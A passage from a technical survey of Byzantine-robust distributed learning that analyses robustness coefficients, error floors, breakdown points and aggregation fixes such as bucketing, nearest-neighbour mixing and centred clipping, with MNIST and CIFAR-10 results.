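Even with worker momentum, an error of order κG² remains when honest workers hold different data. A better rule can lower κ, but only to a limit that depends on the number of Byzantine workers.

### The robustness coefficient κ

Allouah and colleagues introduced κ in *Fixing by Mixing* to put different rules on one scale. Let F be an aggregation rule and x₁, …, xₙ the vectors the server receives. Let S be any set of n − f workers, and let x̄ be the average of their vectors. The rule has robustness coefficient κ if, for all possible vectors and every such set S,

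‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summing over the workers in S.

If S is the set of honest workers, the left side is the rule's squared error and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest vectors. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. If all honest workers send the same vector, the variance is zero and the rule must return that vector exactly. Averaging has no finite κ because its error has no limit.

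No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose 20 of 25 workers send 0, the other five send 4, and f is 5. If the 20 are the honest workers, they all agree, so the rule must return 0. But the honest workers might instead be the five that sent 4 and 15 of those that sent 0. Their average is 1 and their variance is 3, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1. That is a third of the variance, which matches the formula's value of 5/15.

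The table shows the values that Allouah and colleagues derived, without constant factors.

| Rule | κ | n = 25, f = 5 | n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.0102 |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.44 | 0.0103 |
| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.78 | 1.02 |
| Averaging | no finite value | – | – |

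The full bounds are six times these values for the trimmed mean and Krum, and four times for the two medians. When the Byzantine fraction falls from 20% to 1%, κ shrinks by a factor of about 43 for the trimmed mean, but by a factor of less than 2 for the median.

The reason is the number of honest values each rule uses. Byzantine workers can push the trimmed mean no higher than the average of the n − 2f largest honest values, by the limits on sorted values in the seven-worker example. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, that is the average of the top 15 of 20 honest values. They can push the median as high as the 13th-smallest honest value, which is at most the average of the top eight. As f falls, the trimmed mean uses nearly all the honest values, while the median still depends on about half of them. If the honest workers split evenly between −1 and +1, a single Byzantine worker decides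 the median, so the median's κ stays near 1 however many workers there are.

A short calculation turns this into exact values. Suppose k out of m numbers have an average that is t above the average of all m. The other m − k numbers must then average kt/(m − k) below it, so the variance is at least t²k/(m − k). The squared error t² is therefore at most (m − k)/k times the variance. For the trimmed mean with b = f, m is n − f and k is n − 2f, which gives

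κ = f/(n − 2f).

This is the lower limit for any rule, and the trimmed mean reaches it exactly. The full published bound for 25 workers, 2.67, is eight times as high. For the median with an odd number of workers, k is (n + 1)/2 − f and κ is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1), or 1.5 with 25 workers. The median reaches this value if 12 honest workers send 0 and all the other workers send 1.

Squared error and variance are both sums over the parameters, so the same κ applies to vectors of any length. The error of the coordinate-wise rules still has a factor of √d, because the total variance usually grows with the number of parameters, d. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the definition of κ hides this dependence.

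### From κ to the trained model

The convergence theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* covers gradient descent in which honest workers compute exact gradients. The honest loss L must be smooth with constant K, but it need not be convex. With a learning rate of 1/K, the final model θ̂ after T rounds satisfies

‖∇L(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4K · (L(θ₀) − L*)/T,

where θ₀ is the starting model and L* is the lowest possible honest loss. The server cannot observe the honest gradient, so it takes as θ̂ the model at which its own aggregate was shortest.

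To see where the lasting term comes from, let e be the error in the server's aggregate at some round. A step with learning rate 1/K lowers the honest loss by at least

(‖∇L(θ)‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2K).

The loss therefore falls whenever the honest gradient is longer than the error. The definitions of κ and G² limit ‖e‖² to κG². Adding up the steps shows that the average of ‖∇L(θ)‖² over all rounds is at most κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved the bound in this form, without the factor of 4, in *Robust Distributed Learning*.

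With 100 workers, one of them Byzantine, the lasting part of this average is at most about 0.01G² for the trimmed mean and about G² for the median. As Byzantine workers become rarer, the trimmed mean's error disappears, but the median's guarantee hardly improves. The median can leave an error even without an attack, as in the earlier example with three honest workers, where training stopped at a squared gradient of 5.4, about a third of G². If all honest workers have the same loss, G² is zero, and any rule with a finite κ reaches a point where the honest gradient is zero.

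A low κ does not guarantee good results under a particular attack. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with four Byzantine workers and 13 honest ones, which used momentum and held very different mixes of digits. The table shows the best accuracy each rule reached in 800 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
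| Small shifts (*A Little Is Enough*) | 76.2% | 68.7% | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| Honest mean reversed (*Fall of Empires*) | 70.0% | 19.5% | 65.6% | 10.3% |
| Flipped labels | 36.9% | 33.3% | 93.9% | 12.8% |
| Reversed gradients | 27.5% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 51.2% |
| Mimicry | 89.8% | 64.0% | 96.9% | 86.8% |

Averaging without Byzantine workers reached 98.0%. The trimmed mean beat the median under four of the five attacks and about matched it under the fifth, as expected from κ. But the geometric median, which has the same published κ as the coordinate-wise median, did much better than both under most attacks. Some results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for the trimmed mean under flipped labels.

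These results are consistent with the theory, because κ describes the worst possible set of vectors and each attack produces only some of the possible sets. κ can be used to rule out methods with no guarantee, but choosing among the rest by κ alone would be a mistake.

### Two situations with the same messages

The example with 20 zeros and five fours also shows a limit on every training method, including those with no finite κ. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, and a worker whose data favour the value a has the loss (θ − a)²/2. Twenty workers report the gradient θ, as if their data favoured 0, and five report θ − 4, as if their data favoured 4.

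In one situation, the five are Byzantine and the best model is θ = 0. In the other, the five are honest workers with unusual data, and five of the 20 are Byzantine. The best model is then the average over 15 zeros and five fours, θ = 1. The argument has four premises:

1. The server knows nothing about the workers except what they send.
2. A Byzantine worker can send exactly what an honest worker with different data would send, in every round.
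3. Both situations are possible under the server's assumptions. In each, 20 workers are honest and their gradients satisfy the bound G² = 3.
4. The best model is different in the two situations.

By the first two premises, the server receives the same messages in both situations, so it must produce the same model. The best model is 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, so any model is at least 0.5 away from the best one in at least one situation. In that situation, the squared honest gradient is at least 0.25. Choosing the model at random does not help, because the probabilities would also be the same in both situations. More rounds would not help either, because the server still could not tell the situations apart.

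The general case replaces 4 with any value z and uses n workers, f of them Byzantine. The best models are then fz/(n − f) apart, and the honest gradients in the situation with unusual workers have a variance of f(n − 2f)z²/(n − f)². Setting that variance equal to G² gives

(distance between the best models)² = f/(n − 2f) · G².

The server's answer misses one of the best models by at least half this distance, so for any method there is a problem on which

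‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ (1/4) · f/(n − 2f) · G².

When the Byzantine fraction δ is well below one half, f/(n − 2f) is close to δ, and the error floor is of order δG². Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every training method has a floor of this order. If the curvature of the loss is μ instead of 1, the excess loss is at least of order δG²/μ, so the floor is higher for flatter losses.

In the example, the trimmed mean converges to θ = 0, which is correct if the 20 workers are honest. Otherwise, the squared gradient there is 1, which equals κG² and is four times the floor. A method that returned 0.5 would minimize the worst-case error, but it would be wrong even when all the honest workers agree.

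### Testing the premises

A server that trusts one particular worker still faces the same ambiguity, because that worker could be one of the 15 in the example who are honest in both situations. To tell the situations apart, the server would need information about the five workers with unusual data or a clean dataset that represents all honest workers together.

To satisfy the second premise, attackers don't have to see anyone else's updates or coordinate in each round, since each can run the normal training program on invented data. Workers with mislabelled data could cause the same ambiguity without malice. Recording each worker's behaviour over time can help against attacks that imitate sampling noise, but it doesn't help here because every worker behaves consistently from round to round.

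The premise fails inside a data centre whose owner can inspect the training data and repeat a worker's calculation. It may also fail if workers can prove where their data came from. Proof that a worker calculated its gradient correctly would not be enough, because an attacker can carry out the attack by calculating correct gradients on false data.

The problem remains even when more honest workers hold the unusual data. If seven workers report θ − 4 and 18 report θ, the server can infer that at least two of the seven are honest, but it cannot tell whether only two are or all seven. The best model is 0.4 if two are honest and 1.4 if all seven are, so the possible answers are as far apart as before.

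The floor applies to the worst problem for a given G², and many real problems are easier. For example, the differences between honest workers may be unrelated to the direction in which attackers want to move the model. The argument shows only that no method can guarantee a smaller error from G² and δ alone.

The fourth premise may not hold for large models. A network with enough parameters can sometimes fit every honest worker's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the same model, and the best model does not depend on which workers' losses the server includes. Karimireddy and colleagues call this overparameterisation and prove that it allows training to converge to zero gradient despite Byzantine workers. They replace the constant limit G² on the disagreement between honest gradients with B²‖∇L(θ)‖², where B is a constant.

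The honest gradients therefore become more alike as training approaches the shared optimum, so Byzantine updates can't differ from them as much without standing out. A suitable rule's error is proportional to the variance of the honest updates, so it shrinks at the same rate.

The researchers consider this condition realistic for most modern networks, but it cannot hold exactly when honest data conflict. If two hospitals give different diagnoses for the same image, no model that sees only the image can fit both. Nor can a model fit the data of two phone owners who continue the same sentence differently, unless it also receives information that distinguishes them. The theorem also imposes a substantive restriction by requiring B² to be less than a constant divided by δ.

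### A breakdown point below one half

Byzantine workers can cause unlimited error even when one model suits every honest worker. Suppose 15 of 25 workers have losses that do not depend on θ, so they always report a gradient of zero. Five others report θ − z, and the remaining five report θ. Either group of five may be Byzantine.

The best model is θ = z if the workers that report θ − z are honest, and θ = 0 if they are Byzantine. Each model is perfect for all 20 honest workers in its case, but the server again receives the same messages in both cases. Because z can be arbitrarily large, so can the error, even though only a fifth of the workers are Byzantine.

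No constant G² covers this example, because the disagreement grows with the distance from the best model. When the workers that favour z are honest, the average honest gradient is (θ − z)/4 and the mean squared distance from it is 3(θ − z)²/16, which is always three times the squared average. The example therefore satisfies the wider condition introduced earlier, usually called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which limits the mean squared distance to G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖². Here G = 0 and B² = 3. The G² term allows for disagreement that remains at the best model, and the B² term for disagreement that grows with the honest gradient.

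Least-squares regression needs the B² term for the same reason. In an example from *Robust Distributed Learning*, two honest workers each have one data point and predict its target as θ times its input. One worker's input is 1 and its target is 0, so its gradient is θ. The other's input is 0, so its gradient is always zero, whatever its target. The average gradient is θ/2, and the mean squared distance of the workers' gradients from it is θ²/4. No constant bounds that distance for all θ, but the wider condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1. Real datasets contain many such cases, such as a phone that holds little information about how to predict a particular word because its owner never types it.

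Allouah and colleagues proved that under (G, B)-dissimilarity no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

In the example, if a share p of the honest workers have data relevant to θ, then B² = (1 − p)/p. The error becomes unbounded when there are as many Byzantine workers as honest workers with relevant data. At B² = 1, half of the honest workers have relevant data, so this happens when a third of all workers are Byzantine. At B² = 3, only a quarter of the honest workers have relevant data, and the limit falls to a fifth.

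Below the breakdown point, there is still a floor for any method. On some problems,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ (1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The table gives the breakdown point and the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 25 workers, five of them Byzantine.

| B² | Breakdown point | Factor in the error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | no limit |

When B² = 0, these results reduce to the earlier ones for the simple G² bound. The proof uses three groups of workers like those in the example, but the middle group has a slightly curved loss instead of a flat one. The disagreement that G² permits determines how far apart the best models can be.

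### How the two rules compare with this limit

The convergence proof needs only a small change to include B². The squared error of the server's aggregate is now at most κG² + κB²‖∇L(θ)‖². If κB² is less than 1, the honest gradient still outweighs the part of the error that grows with it, and the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2K · (L(θ₀) − L*)/((1 − κB²)T).

For the trimmed mean with b = f, κ is f/(n − 2f), and the condition κB² < 1 is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The trimmed mean therefore tolerates as many Byzantine workers as any method can, and its lasting error is at most four times the floor. Allouah and colleagues wrote that they knew of no rule with the lowest possible κ, so their guarantees stopped at a smaller Byzantine fraction. The exact value of κ for the trimmed mean extends the guarantee to every fraction below 1/(2 + B²).

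The median does much worse by this measure. Its κ is close to 1 even when Byzantine workers are very rare, so the guarantee requires B² to be below about 1. This requirement reflects a real failure. If fewer than half of the honest workers have data relevant to a parameter, most of the gradients for it are zero, so the median is zero too and the parameter never changes.

Heterogeneity can also slow training. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and B² = 2, the trimmed mean has κB² = 2/3. The bound then allows training to take three times as many rounds to reduce the temporary part of the error by the same amount. Allouah and colleagues saw slower training in their experiments but left open whether every robust method must slow down this way.

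It is hard to know B² for a real task. If every honest loss is convex, the condition holds with

G² = (2/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ*)‖² and B² = 2K_max/μ − 1,

where θ* is the best model, K_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss, and μ is the minimum curvature of their average. This G² depends only on the disagreement at the best model, which makes it far smaller than a bound that must hold everywhere. The value of B² can be very pessimistic. If K_max is ten times μ, it is 19, and the guaranteed tolerance is below one Byzantine worker in 21.

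Gaucher and colleagues derived another value, B² = 2Δ²/μ², for workers whose losses differ in curvature by at most Δ. When all the losses have the same curvature, Δ is zero and the breakdown point returns to one half. Different models may still fit each worker's data best, but that difference contributes to G² and not to B².

### Experiments near the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest workers and one to nine Byzantine ones. Each honest worker had images of only one digit, and the Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. The server first averaged each update with those closest to it, a step called nearest-neighbour mixing, and then applied the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum.

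Training failed with all four rules once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. With ten honest workers, training could withstand three Byzantine workers but not four, while the older theory allowed up to nine. The result fits the new theory with a moderate value of B², since a breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2.

The match is suggestive but not a precise test. G and B could be estimated only heuristically, and four rules failing against one attack doesn't prove that every rule would fail. The experiment does show that an honest majority was not enough for these rules. The threshold could be higher for the same task with less varied data.

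Gaucher and colleagues trained logistic regression on MNIST, varying both the mix of digits across workers and the number of Byzantine workers. Fewer Byzantine workers were enough to make training fail when the workers' data differed more. When there were too few to make it fail, the loss still stopped above its minimum, and it stopped higher as the Byzantine fraction or the differences in the data grew.

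The theory also explains successes that the simple G² bound could not. Allouah and colleagues ran least-squares regression with seven honest and three Byzantine workers, giving each honest worker a single data point. Training with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean still worked under four attacks. In a larger test with 20 honest workers, the final error and the theoretical bound rose similarly as the researchers added Byzantine workers. The bound gave useful predictions when Byzantine workers were rare. When they made up more than a quarter of all workers, the bound was uninformative because it exceeded the loss of the untrained model.

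For the MNIST model, the researchers also compared the old and new bounds using estimated values of G and B. The old bound, which uses G² alone, was extremely large because it had to cover the greatest disagreement at any model reached during training. The new bound, which also uses B, was far smaller.

### Tighter bounds for training on random batches

The results so far assume that honest workers compute exact gradients. With random batches, sampling noise adds a term κσ² to the lasting error κG², unless workers use momentum. Ruan and colleagues proved that under (G, B)-dissimilarity, both terms in the bound are divided by 1 − κB².

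B² therefore magnifies the error from both sampling noise and differing data. If κB² is 1/2, both parts of the error double. Momentum does not change the denominator, so it does not prevent the failure at κB² = 1.

The lower bounds for the worst rule with a given κ are of the same order. The limit for all methods depends on the number of Byzantine workers but not on the rule. With one Byzantine worker in 100, that limit is very low, but a rule with a κ near 1 may have an error of order G².

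Ruan and colleagues illustrated the formula with a one-parameter problem. All workers were honest, but the server used an artificial rule whose squared error was always exactly κ times the variance of the gradients. They set κ to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, for which the theory gives upper limits on B² of 20, 10 and 5. The final error grew as B² increased, and a larger κ reduced the range of B² in which training worked. This experiment checks the worst-case mathematics but provides little evidence about how ordinary rules behave on ordinary data.

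### An exact measure of robustness

A proven value of κ is only an upper limit, and a better proof can lower it. Two rules may therefore appear to differ only because researchers have analysed one of them more carefully. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) proposes κ*, the smallest value for which the inequality holds:

κ* = the largest possible value of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² divided by the variance of the vectors in S,

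over all vectors and all sets S of n − f workers. Each rule then has a single coefficient for given values of n and f. The convergence theorems remain valid with κ* in place of κ.

The paper gives new limits for Krum and the first robustness guarantee for MultiKrum. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, κ* is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for the version of MultiKrum that averages the 90 vectors with the lowest totals. The improvement comes from averaging many vectors instead of using one, and the upper limit eventually falls as more vectors are averaged.

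The paper leaves κ* for the trimmed mean and the median as an open problem. The calculation with k out of m numbers gives κ* for the median when n is odd and for the trimmed mean with b = f, where it equals f/(n − 2f). For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean's κ* is 0.125, a quarter of the lowest possible value for that version of MultiKrum.

This makes the trimmed mean optimal by one criterion, in which the goal is to stay close to the honest average and the error is compared with the total variance. The paper words this claim carefully, since other aims lead to other measures. For a model with many parameters, filtering can give a much better guarantee than the trimmed mean if no single direction accounts for much of the variance, but a measure based on total variance does not capture that advantage.

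### Faster training at a lower tolerance

Gaucher and colleagues used the same error bound to reduce the number of communication rounds. A server that combines gradients with a robust rule estimates the honest gradient with a squared error of at most κG² + κB²‖∇L(θ)‖². Existing results on gradient methods with errors of this form therefore apply to training with Byzantine workers, without a separate proof for each aggregation rule.

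Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number K/μ, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest. Accelerated methods, which combine information from successive steps, can reduce this to √(K/μ), which is 10 when K/μ is 100. Gaucher and colleagues designed an accelerated method with a lasting error of the same order as ordinary gradient descent's, about δG²/μ for a rule with a near-optimal κ. Several earlier accelerated methods had a larger lasting error or required B² to be zero.

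The faster method tolerates less disagreement. It requires κB² to be at most of order 1/√(K/μ), which is about 0.1 when the condition number K/μ is 100, while ordinary gradient descent only needs κB² to be below 1. If B² is also 100, the tolerated Byzantine fraction falls from about 1% to 0.1%, ignoring constants. This requirement may not be the best possible, but it is weaker than in earlier work on accelerated methods with this kind of error.

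A second method uses an approximate loss that the server can compute without communication, from either its own small dataset or a trusted worker. The server does more computation between rounds, but the number of rounds depends on Δ/μ instead of K/μ. This can greatly reduce communication when workers' losses have similar curvature. The guarantee still includes an error of order δG²/μ, as expected if the trusted worker cannot be used to identify which unusual workers are honest.

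In the MNIST tests, ordinary gradient descent was much slower than both the accelerated methods and the method based on an approximate loss. The approximate-loss method tolerated about as many Byzantine workers as gradient descent, and both tolerated more than the accelerated methods.

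## Mixing, bucketing and clipping updates

The trimmed mean has the lowest possible κ, but it and the median both did badly under some attacks when workers held very different mixes of digits. Several fixes change the updates before the server combines them. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing both average updates with one another, which makes the honest workers' updates more alike. Centred clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point and then takes the mean.

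### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues designed bucketing for workers with different data. It has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It splits them into groups of s, the buckets, and averages the updates in each.
3. It applies the median or another robust rule to the n/s averages.

Averaging s honest updates divides their variance by s, but one Byzantine update is enough to control the average of its bucket, so the fraction of bad inputs can also grow by a factor of s. With n = 20, f = 2 and s = 2, the server gets ten averages, and the variance of the honest ones is halved. The two Byzantine workers land in different buckets 95% of the time, making two of the ten averages bad and doubling the bad fraction from 10% to 20%.

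Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on why the honest updates differ. In the earlier mimicry example, the honest mean was 0, but the server received 15 values of +1 and ten of −1, so the median was +1. If the server pairs these values at random, about 35% of the pairs average +1, 50% average 0 and 15% average −1. The median of these averages is usually 0, which matches the honest mean.

When honest updates differ only by normally distributed noise, bucketing lets bad workers shift the aggregate further. If 10% of the workers send very low values, they shift the median by about 0.14σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. After bucketing in pairs, the bad fraction is 20% and the noise is σ/√2, so the shift is about 0.23σ. For the trimmed mean, the shift grows from 0.21σ to 0.30σ.

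Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing with s = 2 on the two MNIST tasks where the median had performed poorly on data divided by class. One task had very unequal classes and no attackers, and the other had balanced classes and a mimicry attack.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimicry | Mimicry, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
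| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Bucketing raised the median's accuracy by about 15 points on the unequal classes and 14 under mimicry. Because each unequal class was about half the size of the one before, a model could reach the median's 95.59% by learning only the four largest classes and part of the fifth. Under mimicry, the median with bucketing was still 14 points behind averaging. These comparisons did not include the trimmed mean.

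### Objections to bucketing

Bucketing lowers the number of Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate. With 20 workers, the median tolerates nine without bucketing but only four with buckets of two (s = 2), because five attackers can corrupt half of the ten buckets. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) saw this in an MNIST test with 20 workers in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. The rules they combined with bucketing failed with more than four attackers, while the same rules without bucketing withstood at least six.

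A server can avoid this failure by choosing s according to f. With two Byzantine workers out of 20, s = 4 is safe for the median because it leaves five buckets, of which at most two are bad. With s = 5, half of the four buckets could be bad. The server therefore needs a good upper limit on f, which the median alone does not need. If that limit is close to half the workers, no grouping is safe.

Another objection, from Allouah and colleagues, is that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over the random groupings. Any given grouping will fail to make some sets of honest updates more alike. If the vectors within each bucket are identical, for example, the bucket averages vary as much as the original updates. Attackers can do the most damage in rounds where the grouping reduces the variance least.

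Such extreme groupings are rare if the server draws a new grouping each round and keeps it secret until the updates have arrived. With ten values of +1 and ten of −1, random pairing matches every value with an equal one about once in 730 rounds. The convergence theorem for bucketing also holds in expectation, as theorems for SGD usually do. However, less extreme bad groupings are common. Allouah and colleagues measured the server's error relative to the spread of the honest updates while training on CIFAR-10, with two of 17 workers Byzantine. Under two attacks, the error was larger and less stable with bucketing than with their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing.

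### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Mixing is deterministic. The server replaces each update xᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f updates nearest to xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. It then applies the median or another aggregation rule to the n mixed updates.

The effect of mixing is clearest in cases where the median alone performs worst. Suppose 50 honest workers send +1, 50 send −1 and one Byzantine worker sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but the median is 1. Mixing replaces each +1 with the average of 51 values of +1 and 49 of −1, which is 0.02, and each −1 with the average of 50 values of each, which is 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.02.

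The general argument compares yᵢ, for an honest worker i, with the honest average x̄. Both are averages of n − f updates, and at most f of those updates differ. A Byzantine update can take an honest one's place among the neighbours only if it is at least as close to xᵢ, which limits the damage:

‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (mean squared distance from xᵢ to the honest updates).

Averaged over all honest workers, the mean squared distance on the right is twice the variance of the honest updates. The mixed honest updates are therefore close to x̄, with a mean squared distance of at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. If the rule that follows has robustness coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient κ′ with

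κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

The added 1 is there because mixing can slightly shift the average of the honest updates. With one Byzantine worker in 101, the median's κ is 1, and mixing lowers it to at most 0.16. With mixing, the median's bound falls in proportion to f/n as Byzantine workers become rarer, the same rate as for the best possible rule.

The constant 8 matters when attackers are more common. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, the bound with mixing is 5, whereas the median's κ without mixing is 1.5. Wang and colleagues cite the condition that δ must be below κ/(8 + 9κ) for the bound to show any improvement. For κ = 1, this means fewer than one Byzantine worker in 17. The trimmed mean never meets the condition, because its κ is already the lowest possible.

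Mixing can also make the result slightly worse. In the earlier seven-worker example, the honest values were 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.0. If the two Byzantine workers both send 1.4, mixing moves the median from 1.1 to 1.16, farther from the honest mean. If they both send 100, every honest worker's mixed value is exactly 1.0, and so is the median.

Like Krum, mixing requires the distance between every pair of updates, n(n − 1)/2 in all, so its running time is of order dn². With 1,000 workers, the server has to compute 499,500 distances. Allouah and colleagues suggest that approximate nearest-neighbour searches could reduce the running time.

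### Tests with the median and trimmed mean

Allouah and colleagues also tried both fixes in their MNIST tests with four Byzantine workers out of 17. They used stronger, optimised versions of the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*. The table compares these results with the earlier ones for the median and the trimmed mean alone. All figures are the best accuracy during training.

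| Attack | Median | Trimmed mean | Either rule with bucketing | Median with mixing | Trimmed mean with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 68.7% | 76.2% | 55.9% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Honest mean reversed | 19.5% | 70.0% | 42.8% | 75.2% | 79.9% |
| Flipped labels | 33.3% | 36.9% | 70.2% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Reversed gradients | 28.0% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Mimicry | 64.0% | 89.8% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 96.0% |

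Mixing improved both rules under every attack. The lowest score rose from 19.5% to 75.2% for the median and from 27.5% to 79.0% for the trimmed mean.

With bucketing, the trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median give the same results because they become the same rule. When s = 2, 17 updates form nine buckets, up to four of which may be bad. The trimmed mean must then drop four values from each end, which leaves only the median. This explains why bucketing lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 20 points under small shifts and by 27 points when attackers reversed the honest mean. A server that trims enough to tolerate f bad updates may lose more from bucketing than it gains.

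The theory does not explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean so much. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, would show the benefit. A likely reason for the benefit is that mixing compares whole vectors, while the trimmed mean sorts each parameter separately.

Mixing did not help every rule against every attack. It lowered the geometric median's score under small shifts from 92.0% to 81.3%, but raised its lowest score across the attacks from 57.9% to 75.3%. The figures for every method are also somewhat optimistic, because they are taken from the step at which the model was at its best, which a server without clean test data could not identify.

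On CIFAR-10, with only two of 17 workers Byzantine and milder differences between the workers' data, the median with bucketing stayed near 10% accuracy under small shifts, which is no better than guessing. All the rules with mixing did much better, and they improved further when the workers' data were more similar.

Mixing can also fail when the data differ greatly between workers. In their MNIST tests, Wang and colleagues distributed part of the data among the workers at random and sorted the rest by class before dividing it. With half of the data sorted, rules with mixing stayed accurate even when nine of 20 workers sent an enlarged, reversed copy of the honest mean. With more than 80% sorted, the median, the trimmed mean and other rules failed despite mixing when six of the 20 workers attacked. Honest updates were then so far apart that Byzantine ones were often among their nearest neighbours.

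### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced centred clipping in 2021, in the same paper as their theorem on worker momentum. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, and computes

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

The server leaves an update unchanged if it is within a distance τ of v. Otherwise, it shortens the update's difference from v to length τ and keeps the direction the same. Each worker can therefore move the result by at most τ/n, and f Byzantine workers together by at most δτ. The server can repeat the step with the new v, but one pass is usually enough in practice. Each pass takes about as long as averaging.

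The radius τ is hard to choose. In the seven-worker example, suppose both Byzantine workers send 100 and the previous result was 0.8. With τ = 0.5, one pass gives 1.07, close to the honest mean of 1.0. With τ = 0.1, the server clips nearly every honest value, and the result only reaches 0.87. With τ = 10, the two outliers pull the result to 3.8, and a very large τ makes the rule equivalent to plain averaging.

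The right clipping radius depends on the spread of the honest updates, which the server does not know and which changes during training. The median and the trimmed mean adapt to that spread automatically. Karimireddy and colleagues call choosing the radius automatically an important open question. In their bucketing experiments, they set the radius to τ = 10/(1 − β) for every attack, where β is the momentum coefficient.

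They also tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10 without momentum and found that accuracy hardly depended on the choice. This suggests that the radius matters little against attacks like the ones they used. According to Wang and colleagues, however, the tests showed resistance only to attack vectors that did not exceed honest ones in length. A radius that is too large does the most harm when attackers send very long vectors.

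The same caution applies to centred clipping's high scores in the bucketing table. Plain averaging did equally well without attackers and slightly better under mimicry, so a radius large enough to leave most updates unclipped would produce similar scores. The CIFAR-10 tests with worker momentum described earlier are stronger evidence for centred clipping, which generally did better in them than the median and the trimmed mean.

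The original guarantee covers only Byzantine fractions up to 10%, and its constant is enormous. If ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates, the lasting part of the bound on the squared error is 4,000δρ², or 400ρ² at δ = 0.1. The researchers did not try to optimise it. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound for every δ below one half, with

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

This is 4 at δ = 0.2, compared with an exact value of 1/3 for the trimmed mean. It also requires a radius calculated from the honest mean and variance, neither of which the server can observe.

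### Bias and the truncated-quadratic rule

Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that clipped outliers still shift the result. If the server repeats the clipping step with a fixed radius until v stops changing, it reaches the same point as the Huber rule of Zhao and colleagues, which reduces the weight of distant updates but never to zero. In the seven-worker example with τ = 0.5, that point is about 1.23. The single pass from 0.8 gave a better answer only because the starting point was too low and the outliers were high.

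The pull grows with the differences between honest workers, because a wider spread requires a larger radius. For the radius in their theorem, Wang and colleagues calculated the squared error exactly. If all the outliers lie in the same direction and δ is small enough, it equals

δ/(1 − 2δ) · (variance of the honest updates).

The bias can build up over many rounds. But δ/(1 − 2δ) equals f/(n − 2f), the lowest κ that any rule can have, so clipping does no worse in this case than the best possible rule does in its worst case. The criticism is that clipping makes an error this large even when the outliers are obvious.

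Their alternative, the truncated-quadratic rule, discards any update further than τ from the current estimate and counts the others in full. An attacker just inside the cutoff can still move the estimate in the first pass as much as a clipped outlier would, and an honest worker with very unusual data may lose all its influence. The proven κ is the same as for clipping, so the rule has no proven worst-case advantage.

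To set the radius, the server estimates the honest mean with the coordinate-wise median. It estimates the spread of each parameter from the median distance between the workers' values and that estimate. This method ignores rare data to some extent, as the median does. If 21 workers send +1/8 for a parameter and three send −7/8, the estimated spread is zero.

Wang and colleagues compared the rules on MNIST, using momentum and 20 workers, six of them Byzantine. The table shows their results when 70% of the data was sorted by class.

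| Attack | Trimmed mean | Median | Huber rule | Truncated-quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean reversed and enlarged | 15.5% | 9.2% | 82.3% | 95.8% |
| Reversed gradients | 10.3% | 36.0% | 9.8% | 93.8% |
| Flipped labels | 88.1% | 90.2% | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| Random noise | 93.0% | 92.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
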